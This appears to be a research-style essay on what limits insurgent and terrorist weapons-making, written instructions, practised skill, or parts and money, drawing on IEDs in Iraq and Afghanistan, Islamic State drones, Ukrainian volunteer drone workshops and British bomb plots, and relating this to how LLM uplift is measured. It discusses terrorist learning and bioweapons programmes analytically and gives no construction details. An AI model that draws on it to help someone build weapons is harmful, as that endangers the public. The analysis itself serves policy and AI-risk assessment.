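# Are written instructions the bottleneck? Evidence from insurgent weapons innovation and its meaning for AI uplift

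## What know-how is, and the three conflicts that test it

Armed groups that cannot buy weapons from a state's factories often make their own, and in some wars civilians make weapons for their country's army. Both need information, which may come from a document, a video or a teacher, as well as practical skill, parts, money, a workspace and a way of organising the work. Researchers on terrorism and insurgency have long disagreed about which of these holds such makers back most. The question now also matters for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, because an LLM can write instructions and answer questions about them. How much that helps an attacker depends on how far a lack of instructions was holding the attacker back. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article on the Georgetown Journal of International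 Affairs website, argues that threat assessments often overrate written knowledge and underrate practical skill. Roadside bombs and small drones are far simpler than biological weapons, but people have made them in large numbers in documented wars, so their history can help test such arguments.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down and a reader who has never met the author can use, such as a bus timetable or the quantities in a cake recipe. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words and usually gain by doing the thing or by working beside someone skilled. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase "we can know more than we can tell" to argue against the belief that new techniques would soon let anyone engineer living organisms. In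 the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), the political scientist Michael Kenney makes nearly the same distinction using the Greek words techne, for general technical knowledge, and metis, for practical skill that people gain by experience in a particular place.

Knowledge can be tacit for different reasons, so a better document could supply only some of it. Jefferson and her co-authors divide tacit knowledge into three kinds, weak, somatic and communal, using a scheme she had developed earlier with James Revill from the writings of the sociologist Harry Collins.

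Weak tacit knowledge is know-how that someone could write down but has not. For example, a cook whose oven runs hot might take every cake out ten minutes early but leave this out of the recipe, having forgotten that other ovens behave differently. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls this knowledge "relational" and describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". People may keep it secret, or an expert may not realise what the learner needs to hear. Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, and later concluded that much of what they had learned from one another was relational. Until somebody writes this knowledge down, though, the learner still has to meet a person who has it.

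Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. A beginner can read a perfect account of balance and steering and will still fall off, and the remedy is practice, perhaps with someone running alongside. Communal tacit knowledge is know-how held by a team rather than by one person. In a restaurant kitchen on a busy night, the cook at the grill, the pastry cook and whoever calls out the orders have learned to fit their work together, and none of them could run the evening alone. If half of them leave, the recipes stay on the shelf and the food comes out late. (Collins's own version is wider, covering what a whole society knows. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, in his example, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.)

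Collins says the kinds usually occur together, so a real task rarely falls wholly under one of them. The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge also moves. Revill and Jefferson, in a paper the University of Sussex posted online in 2023, argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. For example, a film of a baker's hands conveys more about kneading than a paragraph does, though the viewer still has to practise.

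### Bottlenecks and uplift

A bottleneck is the input whose improvement would raise the result most if the other inputs stayed the same. Another cookbook will not help a bakery with one small oven sell more bread. A second oven would, until the flour or the bakers ran short. The bottleneck therefore depends on the situation rather than the craft, and it moves when someone relieves it. The Washington Post's *As Ukraine runs low on ammo, civilians build troops DIY drones* (2024), for example, describes a ten-day course for military drone pilots that Oleksii Asanov, a Ukrainian IT worker, had helped set up. Its first graduates went back to the front and complained that they now had the skill but no drones to fly.

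Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the open internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way for novices, meaning people with little or no earlier training in the task. Other organisations use the word differently, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out. A paper from RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK AI Safety Institute has linked the term to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI seldom uses the term, but has applied it to the difference between one model version and the next.

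An uplift figure therefore means little unless we know the task and what the LLM is being compared with. The comparison is easy to overlook with armed groups. A recruit who can ask an experienced bomb-maker already has better help than a search engine, so an LLM probably adds less for that recruit than for a beginner working alone.

### Four meanings of capability

Scientists at a 2014 workshop held by Jefferson and colleagues drew an analogy with aircraft. Engineers build planes systematically from well-understood parts, but this does not enable any member of the public to build one, make it fly and use it for commercial transport. These are separate achievements, and "capability" can likewise mean different things when analysts apply it to improvised weapons: making one device that works, making many, using them well, or keeping them effective once the enemy adapts.

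Written instructions are most likely to be the bottleneck when someone is making a single device, because the builder has to succeed only once and may have time to fail first. A clear document can provide much of what the builder lacks if the missing knowledge is weak tacit knowledge, but less if the work requires trained manual skill.

Making many devices is a different problem, since the instructions for the first also work for the thousandth. Output then depends on money, parts, workers and a way to catch bad work. At Klyn Drones, a volunteer workshop in a Kyiv basement, the pace of production depends on how successfully the group raises funds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *On Ukraine's homefront, a DIY drone industry helps fill military's needs*. Know-how still matters at this scale, but much of it is shared knowledge of who does which job, who tests the result and who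 is told when a batch goes wrong.

The people who use a weapon are often not the people who made it. Drone pilots need hours of practice, which a state can organise in a way a hidden cell cannot. Seigneur writes in *From Florist to Drone Maker* that Ukrainian authorities reported training more than 5,000 drone operators in 2025 alone. Better building instructions would not have replaced that training.

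Keeping weapons effective is the hardest of the four to get from a document, because the document ages. When Seigneur visited Klyn in late 2025, its engineers were altering the drones batch by batch because conditions varied along the front and changed quickly. Such changes can spread through a whole force. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that one type of drone that the enemy cannot jam now makes up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A maker who follows last season's instructions exactly may therefore build an outdated drone. To keep up, the maker needs quick reports from users and someone who can redesign the device in response, so new engineering work, by a person or a machine, would help more than a larger library of instructions.

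Some disputes about documents may come down to this ambiguity. Two people can agree on all the facts, yet one says the internet is enough because they are thinking of one working device, while the other says it isn't because they are thinking of a campaign lasting years.

### The three conflicts

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made the improvised explosive device (IED), a bomb built outside regular arms production, the characteristic weapon of insurgents. After the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, both Sunni insurgents and Shia militias used IEDs against American and allied troops. In Afghanistan the main users were the Taliban. Some of the makers had state backing. According to the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iraq* (2019), Iran-backed militants were probably responsible for at least 603 of the 3,534 American deaths in action, from all weapons, in Iraq between May 2003 and January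 2019. IED incidents in Iraq fell from nearly 24,000 in 2007 to just over 1,100 in the first nine or ten months of 2010, according to Pellerin's *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight* (2010). In Afghanistan they rose from 2,677 in 2007 to 8,994 in 2009. IEDs caused 59 percent of American casualties in Afghanistan from 2009 to 2011 (8,680 of 14,627), according to official data in Common Dreams' *How the US Quietly Lost the IED War in Afghanistan* (2012).

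The Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, turned small commercial drones into weapons. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, dates the first deaths to October 2016, when a bomb hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining it. Rassler thinks the group had probably spent at least a year planning before this apparently sudden start. By the spring of 2017, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, it was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month. Its drone use then fell as quickly as it had risen, and observers reported only seven sightings in September 2017. The drones did not kill large numbers of people, but the head of US Special Operations Command called them the "most daunting problem" of 2016.

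In Ukraine, civilians built first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies using a live camera feed and often uses only once, against a target. After Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022 left the army short of ammunition, Asanov and some friends started SocialDrone, a group that published instructions for assembling the drones at home and asked volunteers to send in the results. The group received five drones at first, seven the next week, then 13, and by February 2024 it received 400 in one week, The Washington Post reported. Late that year, its 1,200 volunteers were making about 700 a week, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The volunteers don't handle explosives, which soldiers add at the front.

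Ukraine is a state at war, not an insurgency, but it belongs here because its civilians built weapons from openly shared instructions, so their workshops are an unusually direct test of what instructions can do. Almost everything else was in the volunteers' favour. A government minister urged citizens to assemble drones at home, according to The Counteroffensive, a news site covering the war, and nobody had to hide from the police. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) credit Ukraine's results with drones to a whole "crew" of soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools, not just the aircraft. The home builders were also a small part of the national effort. In 2024 the government set aside $2 billion for at least a million FPV drones, according to the American broadcaster NPR, and Seigneur puts that year's production at more than two million. SocialDrone's 700 a week would be about 36,000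 a year, under 2 percent of Seigneur's figure.

### What the record leaves out

Researchers study groups that succeeded far more than groups that tried and gave up. The same bias appears in how learning is defined. *Terrorist Learning*, an article proposing a framework for the subject, objects that RAND's large study of how terrorist groups learn counted only changes that benefit the group, which leaves out wrong lessons. This is a serious gap when judging whether documents matter. If every successful group turned out to have owned manuals, the manuals might have made the difference, or dozens of failed groups might have owned the same ones. Only evidence about the failed groups could settle this, and most of them left no trace. SocialDrone's instruction video, for example, had more than 400,000 views in its first five months or so, and the group received about 5,000 drones in roughly its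 first year. Most viewers surely never meant to build anything, but nobody knows how many started and gave up, and the journalists who visited met people who had finished.

Much of the record also comes from the armies fighting the insurgents. The incident figures for Iraq and Afghanistan come from the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), the Pentagon's agency for countering roadside bombs. Its Afghan data count bombs that exploded or were found first. *Pentagon Report Shows Huge Jump in IED Attacks in Afghanistan* (2010) notes JIEDDO's warning that a "significant number" of others may be missing. These would include bombs that failed and stayed in the ground, so the figures may overstate the makers' skill. The counts also rise and fall with the number of troops and the amount of fighting.

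JIEDDO also had its own performance to defend. In October 2010 its director told reporters that "we're making progress" in Afghanistan, when incidents that year had already passed the total for 2009. According to a commentary on the defence website War on the Rocks, government auditors found that six years into its work JIEDDO still had no "strategic, outcome-related goals" against which to judge such a statement.

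The Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* describes 21 internal Islamic State documents from Mosul. They are valuable because their writers were not addressing the public, but they are only what happened to survive, and the centre that published them is part of the US Military Academy at West Point. Rassler treats the group's videos, by contrast, as carefully edited propaganda that shows the bombs that hit. Ukrainian workshops also show donors film of successful strikes, because it raises money for the next batch.

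## Three answers to what limits weapons capability

There are three main answers to what usually holds weapon makers back. Some criminal laws and the safety rules of AI companies are based on the view that it is a lack of information. Sociologists and others who have studied weapons laboratories tend to say it is a lack of practice. Analysts who follow shipments and payments say it is a lack of parts, money and organisation. Much of the evidence comes from state nuclear and biological programmes, so it should be applied to roadside bombs only with caution.

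### The case for information

British law treats some information as a danger in itself. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, and a later amendment added viewing such material on the internet. The maximum sentence is 15 years, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. Preparing terrorist acts is a separate offence that carries up to life, but prosecutors must prove a specific intent to commit terrorism. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that section 58 requires no proof of a terrorist purpose (Inner Temple Library, *Regina v G*, 2009).

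The reasoning is clearest for an attacker who works alone. Hall (2025), the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, writes in the annual report *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* that lone actors now dominate the threat in Great Britain and that their "portal to terrorism is simply the internet". A lone attacker has no experienced colleague to ask and may have only documents to learn from. If police wait for proof of intent, the attacker may have built a bomb by then. And once someone posts a document, people unknown to the police can easily copy it, so it is worth stopping early.

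Innocent people read the same material. Parliament addressed this with a defence of "reasonable excuse", and the *Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019* specifies that it covers journalism, academic research and people who had no reason to believe the document contained such information. A harder problem for the information answer is that a document can easily be "likely to be useful" to an attacker without supplying what the attacker lacks. Someone could support section 58 as a way to catch dangerous people early and still doubt that a shortage of documents prevents many attacks.

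Chatbots complicate the law because it was written for documents that a person has or looks at. According to Computer Weekly, Hall has suggested that a suitable chatbot could replace downloaded instructions, but has called it an open question how much current systems would help terrorist groups in practice. If a chatbot supplies the instructions, the company that runs it becomes an obvious place to control them.

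AI companies have accepted some of that role. Several have set thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that affect whether and how they release a model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compared the thresholds of Amazon, where several of them work, with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They find that the companies' frameworks largely share three criteria: the users are non-experts, the model gives expert-level instruction that adds materially to what people could already find, and this lets them reliably make and use a weapon. The wording varies, with OpenAI writing of "novice actors" and Amazon of a "non-subject matter expert". Meta's baseline for what people could already find includes textbooks, the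 internet and existing AI. Only Amazon's framework explicitly requires reliability for these weapons.

For most types of weapon in their experiment, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant science but not to have finished a degree in it. They excluded people with no training because such people could not turn guidance into action, and experts because they "already possess sufficient knowledge" to plan or carry out an attack without a model. In this form, the information answer is a claim about people who know enough to follow good instructions but not enough to do without them. Those who think practice is the limit would dispute that experts' knowledge is sufficient.

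### The case for practice

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that we could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons, though people often say this is impossible. Textbook physics will survive, but designing a weapon also takes judgement and skill that exist in people. If designers stop working and train no successors, their skill dies with them. A later generation could build nuclear weapons again, but it would have to go through something like the original invention.

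Their evidence is how hard it was to copy the atomic bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design the United States was about to test. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet their copy took four years, slightly longer than the original, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Britain, several of whose scientists had worked on the American bomb, also took longer than the original project and ended up with a significantly different design.

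These cases do not cleanly separate skill from materials. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so some of the four years went to materials rather than skill. A better test would hold the materials fixed, and *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) describes something close to that. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos and the backing of the same government. Their first two tests still failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. However, Livermore was deliberately trying new designs, so a lack of skill may not fully explain the failures.

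Dennis's example from peaceful science makes a fairer comparison, because nobody was keeping secrets. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but builders elsewhere often could not get theirs to work without one of his students. Even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist, hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure his would work.

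Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, focuses on teams and their managers rather than individuals. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, based on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, she concludes that lack of specialised knowledge is the greatest barrier. In an article also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) adds that even a programme with the right information and expertise can fail, because success depends on intangible factors.

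Her main example, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory received extensive written procedures and samples from the Russian institute that had designed an anthrax weapon, but its staff could not produce the weapon until a team of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the procedures to the site took another three years, bringing the total to five, and the result differed from the original. The staff were trained and had state funding, so on this view the claim that experts already know enough looks doubtful. She argues that a covert group has a further handicap, because the secrecy that protects it also hinders learning.

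Practice may matter less for simpler weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly. Skill also doesn't fully explain who attacks, since most people who have it have no wish to use it this way. The FBI concluded that a biological weapons researcher employed by the US government was responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, the Combating Terrorism Center recounts. That case fits the practice answer well, but Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that such attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year.

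### The case for parts, money and organisation

Some analysts trace captured weapons and purchase records back to the suppliers. Rassler's report on the Islamic State's drones, for instance, looks closely at how the group obtained them. On this view, many people know roughly how to make a weapon, or could find out, but far fewer can pay for the parts, get them to one place and keep the work going.

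Nuclear history also offers good evidence for this side. By its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had bought a lot of equipment but had not produced enough nuclear material for one bomb. Gupta and colleagues similarly see theft and smuggling of material as the main nuclear risk, so the nuclear part of their study, unlike the rest, set no minimum education for participants.

Organisation can hold up a project even when the science is known. Word of nuclear fission reached the United States around the end of 1938, but President Roosevelt gave initial approval for a serious weapons effort only in October 1941, Dennis writes. A government committee had achieved little in the meantime. The army later chose General Leslie Groves to run the project because he had built the Pentagon. Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses management, but mainly because good managers help a team learn. In this account, management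 matters because somebody has to hire the staff, find the money and make sure everything arrives.

Governments act on this answer when they regulate suppliers. Hall notes that Britain placed new duties on sellers of explosive precursors and poisons after the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Klyn Drones also fits this answer because it depends on fundraising.

Pakistan is the awkward case. If news reports are right, China gave it bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis judges that this barely sped up the programme, because its staff still had to learn how to build a bomb. This also counts against the information answer.

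### When a maker needs everything at once

Many researchers would not name a single limit, because they see the inputs to weapons capability as what economists call complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are present. RAND's 2005 study of learning in terrorist groups takes this view of knowledge. The Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland's conflict, reportedly got plans for mortars from military reference books, but it still had to develop the expertise to make the mortars properly and use them well. The study says that obtaining a document is usually "only a group's first step". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions.

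How much better instructions help depends on how the inputs combine. A hypothetical group might have instructions good enough for 100 devices a month, enough skilled workers for 10, and enough parts for 30. If output equals the smallest of these, the group makes 10 a month, and better instructions add nothing. Training more workers raises output until it reaches 30, when parts become the bottleneck.

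Someone trying to make a single device might have a 90 percent chance of getting the instructions right, a 20 percent chance of having enough skill and a 50 percent chance of finding the parts. If these are independent, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 9 percent. Perfect instructions would raise it only to 10 percent, while perfect skill would raise it to 45 percent. In this case better instructions always help a little, and they would help a lot if they were the weak point.

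One input can sometimes replace another, which neither sum allows for. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard laboratory method for copying DNA. At first, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Later, manufacturers built much of that skill into machines that laboratories could buy, which moved the bottleneck from practice towards money.

### What each answer predicts

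If information is scarce, new makers should appear soon after a new document becomes available, even in places where nobody has met an expert. If practice is scarce, capability should appear where experienced makers go and fade when they stop working. If supply is scarce, unrelated groups should acquire the same weapon at about the same time, when its parts become cheap.

| | Information is scarce | Practice is scarce | Parts, money or organisation are scarce | All are needed |
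|---|---|---|---|---|
| When capability spreads | Soon after a usable document appears | After skilled people arrive, or after long trial and error | After parts become cheap or a sponsor pays | After the last missing input arrives |
| Where it spreads | Wherever people can read the document | Near veterans, trainers and working teams | Near markets and sponsors | Where the other inputs already exist |
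| Documents disappear | Newcomers fail | Little changes | Little changes | Newcomers suffer more than experienced groups |
| Skilled people leave | Successors relearn from documents | Quality falls, perhaps for years | Output recovers if the group can hire | Loss depends on what the group wrote down |
| Parts run short | Makers read up on substitutes | Makers must relearn with substitutes | Output falls until supply returns | Output falls once parts become the tightest input |
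| Work stops for a generation | Documents preserve the capability | The capability fades | It returns with funding and supply | Practice becomes the bottleneck |

Real cases seldom fit just one column. A foreign sponsor may send manuals, trainers and parts in the same month, and a government that arrests a bomb-maker usually seizes the workshop as well. The effect of removing documents is especially hard to study because copies survive.

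### Where the answers part

Whether documents are enough depends partly on what counts as success. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of chemical and biological plots that includes failures. Of 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 214 led to its use, but only 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 led to use and none caused 100 or more casualties. These figures suggest that using a weapon at all is much easier than causing mass casualties with it, but they do not show whether the other plots failed because the plotters lacked skill or materials or because police intervened. Kenney doubts that militants can get the practical skill they need from written sources.

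A second disagreement is about whether know-how can be transferred without moving the people who have it. Stepnogorsk suggests it often cannot, but the Soviet bomb suggests a capable state can develop for itself the know-how it cannot import. Dennis therefore thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, though it will cause more early failures and delay. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where newer nuclear states found their skilled workers if they were not recruiting former Soviet scientists. If they trained their own, watching for travelling experts would miss those workers.

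The practice and supply camps can both support cutting off supplies, but for different reasons. A supply analyst expects export controls to work because the maker runs out of something. Ouagrham-Gormley expects them to work because they push a programme towards mismatched equipment from several sources, which exposes gaps in its knowledge and forces more research. The difference should show once the maker finds a substitute. If production soon returns to normal, parts were the problem, but if it stays low while staff learn to use the new equipment, a lack of practice was also holding it back.

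The camps disagree most about AI. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a chatbot's instructions are still explicit knowledge, and that a beginner cannot tell when they are wrong. According to a George Mason University (2024) summary of her views, new tools also create problems that take new expertise to solve. American weapons designers similarly insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that their enormous computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement. On the other side, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says that AI-enabled biology tools can reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of attempts needed to make biological weapons. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argues that basic laboratory skill was already a weak barrier. If AI does reduce the number of failed attempts, it replaces some practice and saves some materials, which earlier documents could not do merely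 by being clearer.

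## Whether attackers can learn from documents alone

Would-be bombers in Britain, Spain and the United States have long been able to find instructions online, but few have known an experienced bomb-maker. People with only documents should do nearly as well as people with a teacher if a lack of information is what holds attackers back, and much worse if the problem is a lack of practice. Insurgents in a war zone usually have comrades to learn from, so it is harder to tell how much they learned from documents.

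### Kenney's fieldwork in Britain and Spain

Michael Kenney, who applied the terms techne and metis to terrorism, concluded that terrorists learned mostly through hands-on training from other terrorists, and that the internet mattered much less. He spent five months in Britain and Spain studying how Islamist militants learn, with the Madrid train bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 7 July 2005 as his main cases. In an account for the National Institute of Justice, he says he interviewed many militants, including former Guantánamo Bay detainees and members of the British Islamist group al-Muhajiroun. He also interviewed dozens of police and intelligence officials and read court documents.

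Kenney (2010) argues in *Beyond the Internet* that a website can spread techne (technical knowledge) but does little to spread metis (practical skill). He suggests this is one reason al-Qaeda had made so little use of the internet for training. Another possible reason is that al-Qaeda had camps in Pakistan and didn't need a substitute.

However, his evidence supports camps less than one might expect. Camp instructors teach techne too, often the same steps as the manuals, and some camps let students fire a weapon or set off a bomb only on the last day, to avoid attention. Much of the metis in his cases was local knowledge that no camp could teach. The London bombers had grown up in Britain and knew how to get around without arousing suspicion. Two of the men al-Qaeda first chose as pilots for the 11 September 2001 attacks had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but they struggled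 even to rent an apartment in California. Their replacements had lived in Germany for years. In Madrid, the problem was the supply of explosives, and the plotters solved it because drug dealers among them knew a former miner who could get them.

The successful attackers weren't experts either. In the National Institute of Justice's *How Terrorists Learn*, a 2009 interview, Kenney says that basic mistakes and "sheer sloppiness" ran through both the Madrid and London attacks. This somewhat weakens the argument that attackers need practice. If careless people can kill dozens, someone learning from documents doesn't need to become an expert to carry out one successful attack.

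### Plots with and without training

Kenney contrasts the London bombings of July 2005 with the car bombs that failed in London and Glasgow in 2007. The four bombers in 2005 killed 52 people, and two of them, Mohammed Siddique Khan and Shehzad Tanweer, had trained in Pakistan. The 2007 attackers, whom Kenney describes as medical doctors, were better educated but lacked bomb-making skill. Gill, Corner and colleagues report in *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, a study of convicted terrorists in Britain, that the 2007 attackers had researched bomb-making online.

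A second group attacked London's transport on 21 July 2005, two weeks after the first, and its bombs failed. Its members later said the attack was a hoax, which would make the failure useless as evidence about skill, but the Court of Appeal rejected this claim (JURIST, *UK court rejects appeal by convicted London bombing plotters*, 2008). The two July attacks are not a comparison between trained and untrained bombers, because Muktar Said Ibrahim, one of the 21 July bombers, had also received explosives training from al-Qaeda in Pakistan, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *A Biography of Rashid Rauf*. Two men who had travelled there with him died in an accident during the training.

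Rashid Rauf, a British member of al-Qaeda, dealt with both groups in Pakistan. He attributed the difference to how much contact he had with the men after they went home. Khan stayed in touch, and Rauf advised him by phone and online message when Khan ran into technical problems. Ibrahim had left in a hurry before his visa expired, and he stopped answering through the agreed channels. This account comes from a report that European and American security services believe Rauf wrote, and he had an interest in crediting his own help.

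If Rauf was right, though, his account doesn't fully support either side. Camp training was not enough, which counts against a simple version of the practice answer. Advice from thousands of miles away, mostly in words, made up the difference. But Khan already had some hands-on experience and could describe what was going wrong, and Rauf had arranged his training, so the advice was closer to a conversation between colleagues than to a manual.

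*Terrorism, counterterrorism, and the Internet* (Mueller and Stewart, 2015) reviewed 61 cases of Islamist terrorism aimed at the United States after 11 September 2001. Some plotters looked up bomb-making online, but only the brothers who attacked the Boston Marathon in 2013 built a bomb that worked. They used an article from a jihadist online magazine and killed three people. Federal prosecutors later suggested in a court filing that the brothers would have found the bombs hard to make without training or help, but did not identify a helper. By contrast, a man with several weeks of training in Pakistan tried to bomb Times Square in 2010 and failed.

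| Attack | How the attackers learned | Outcome | What else may have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 7 July 2005 | Two of four trained in Pakistan, followed by remote advice | 52 people killed | MI5 was busy with other plots |
| London, 21 July 2005 | At least one trained in Pakistan, then lost touch with his handler | Bombs failed | Hurried departure; two trained companions dead |
| London and Glasgow, 2007 | Online research | Car bombs failed | Little sign of earlier practice |
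| Times Square, 2010 | Several weeks of training in Pakistan | Bomb failed | Suitable material was hard to buy |
| Boston, 2013 | Online article, possibly with other help | Three people killed | Simpler devices |

One of the three attacks with camp training worked, and so did one of the two without it. Five famous attacks are far too few to give a success rate, but they show that camp training was neither sufficient nor always necessary for a working bomb. The deadliest of the five, though, had the most expert help.

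The Boston article also shows how much depends on the reader. New York police arrested Jose Pimentel in 2011 while he was working from the same article, before he had finished anything. Mueller and Stewart, who call him "hapless", note that the police then took about a day to put together three bombs of the type he had been trying to make. The basic idea was therefore enough for people with the right skills.

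### Why plots fail

A plot can fail for reasons unrelated to the plotters' skill. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Could 7/7 Have Been Prevented?* (2009), a report by the parliamentary body that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, describes a group planning a large bomb in 2004. MI5, the domestic security service, was already watching the group's leader when staff at a storage depot became suspicious of what the group was keeping there and called the police. MI5 secretly swapped the material for something harmless, so the bomb could not have worked however skilled the plotters were, and the police arrested them a few weeks later.

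This group also brought in an electronics expert from Canada to advise its leader on part of the device. His visit helped convince MI5 that the leader was planning an attack. A group that has to bring in a teacher gives the police another person to notice, unlike someone reading alone at home.

A lack of police work can also help explain why an attack succeeded. During the same operation, MI5 saw Khan and Tanweer meeting the group's leader but did not know who they were. It was devoting nearly all its resources to people it had heard discussing an attack. When it later returned to the remaining contacts, who numbered more than 4,000 from telephone records alone, new plots kept interrupting the work. Khan's training may have helped him build a bomb, but he also needed time to build it, which the 2004 group did not get.

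Larger counts of plots also cannot show how many failed for lack of skill and how many for other reasons. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Britain Is the Perfect Terror Target* covers 142 Islamist plots in Europe between January 2014 and May 2017. Plotters chose explosives in 28 percent of them, or about 40, and only six of those plots injured or killed anyone. The article gives three reasons: suitable material is hard to get, plotters have to avoid detection, and building a device takes expertise. Mueller and Stewart cite the political scientist Louis Klarevas, who says that the public in the United States cannot buy the chemicals needed for sophisticated explosives. The Times Square bomber apparently used an unsuitable material because the right one was hard to buy, so he may have failed as much for lack of supplies as for lack of skill.

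Kenney's account suggests that police work and lack of practice are hard to separate. Militants have to practise to become competent, but practising exposes them to neighbours and the police. Those who practise less make more mistakes, which can also give them away. Even Ramzi Yousef, the main figure behind the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and often described as an explosives genius, set off bombs by accident. He once started a small fire in his apartment, and the police who searched it found a laptop containing his plans. Policing can therefore keep plotters from practising enough, even when they all have good instructions.

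So the record of failed plots supports the view that attackers need practice less firmly than Kenney's conclusion suggests. Some of those plotters would have failed even with better skills, and some might have succeeded with the skills they had if nobody had been watching. Better evidence for the importance of practice comes from attacks that the police did not stop but in which the device failed, such as the 2007 car bombs.

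### Who learns online

The quality of online teaching has also changed. In *The Internet*, Stenersen (2008) examined the training material on jihadist websites, who produced it and why. She found a vast amount of material but few organised efforts by al-Qaeda to train people with it, and she described the internet as a "resource bank" used mainly by self-radicalised sympathisers, not a virtual training camp. Mueller and Stewart cite her judgement that some of the manuals contained "utter nonsense". A beginner who failed with one of those manuals might have lacked good instructions as well as practice, so early failures don't show what accurate ones could have done.

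She returned to the subject in 2013 with *‘Bomb-Making for Beginners’*, a study of online courses in which jihadists tried to teach one another. The courses had few active participants but attracted a lot of interest. In a later paper, *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms*, she says that training material has become better at teaching, which makes self-study easier, especially for people acting alone. Interactive sessions seem to have become rarer, at least on open platforms, though some have probably moved to encrypted apps where researchers can't see them. She calls such interaction a potentially powerful tool that jihadists have not fully exploited.

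Gill and his colleagues studied 223 people whom British courts had convicted of terrorist offences, or who had died carrying out an attack in Britain, from 1990 to 2014. They excluded Irish republicans because press reports rarely mentioned their online activities. The researchers found that 54 percent of the offenders had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended to do, and 32 percent had used online resources to prepare for an attack. One in ten had gone online to overcome a specific obstacle in planning an attack.

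Extreme-right offenders learned online more often than jihadist-inspired ones. The "3.39 times more likely" that Gill and colleagues report is an odds ratio, so it exaggerates the gap if read as a ratio of probabilities. If half of the jihadist-inspired offenders had learned online, an odds ratio of 3.39 would put the extreme-right share at about 77 percent, roughly one and a half times as high. The researchers suggest that Britain's extreme right had fewer people nearby to learn from, so its members went online instead.

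The difference may not hold elsewhere. Gill and other colleagues found the reverse in an earlier sample of 119 terrorists from several countries who had acted alone or in isolated pairs. In that sample, 65 percent of the al-Qaeda-inspired attackers had learned about their method online, compared with 37 percent of the right-wing ones. Those jihadists had no cell either, which could explain why they also turned to the internet, but not why a larger share of them did so than of the right-wing attackers. Easy access to guns may partly explain the gap, since another study by Gill and Corner found that attackers in the United States learned online less often than those elsewhere, and someone who can buy a gun has less need to learn to build a bomb.

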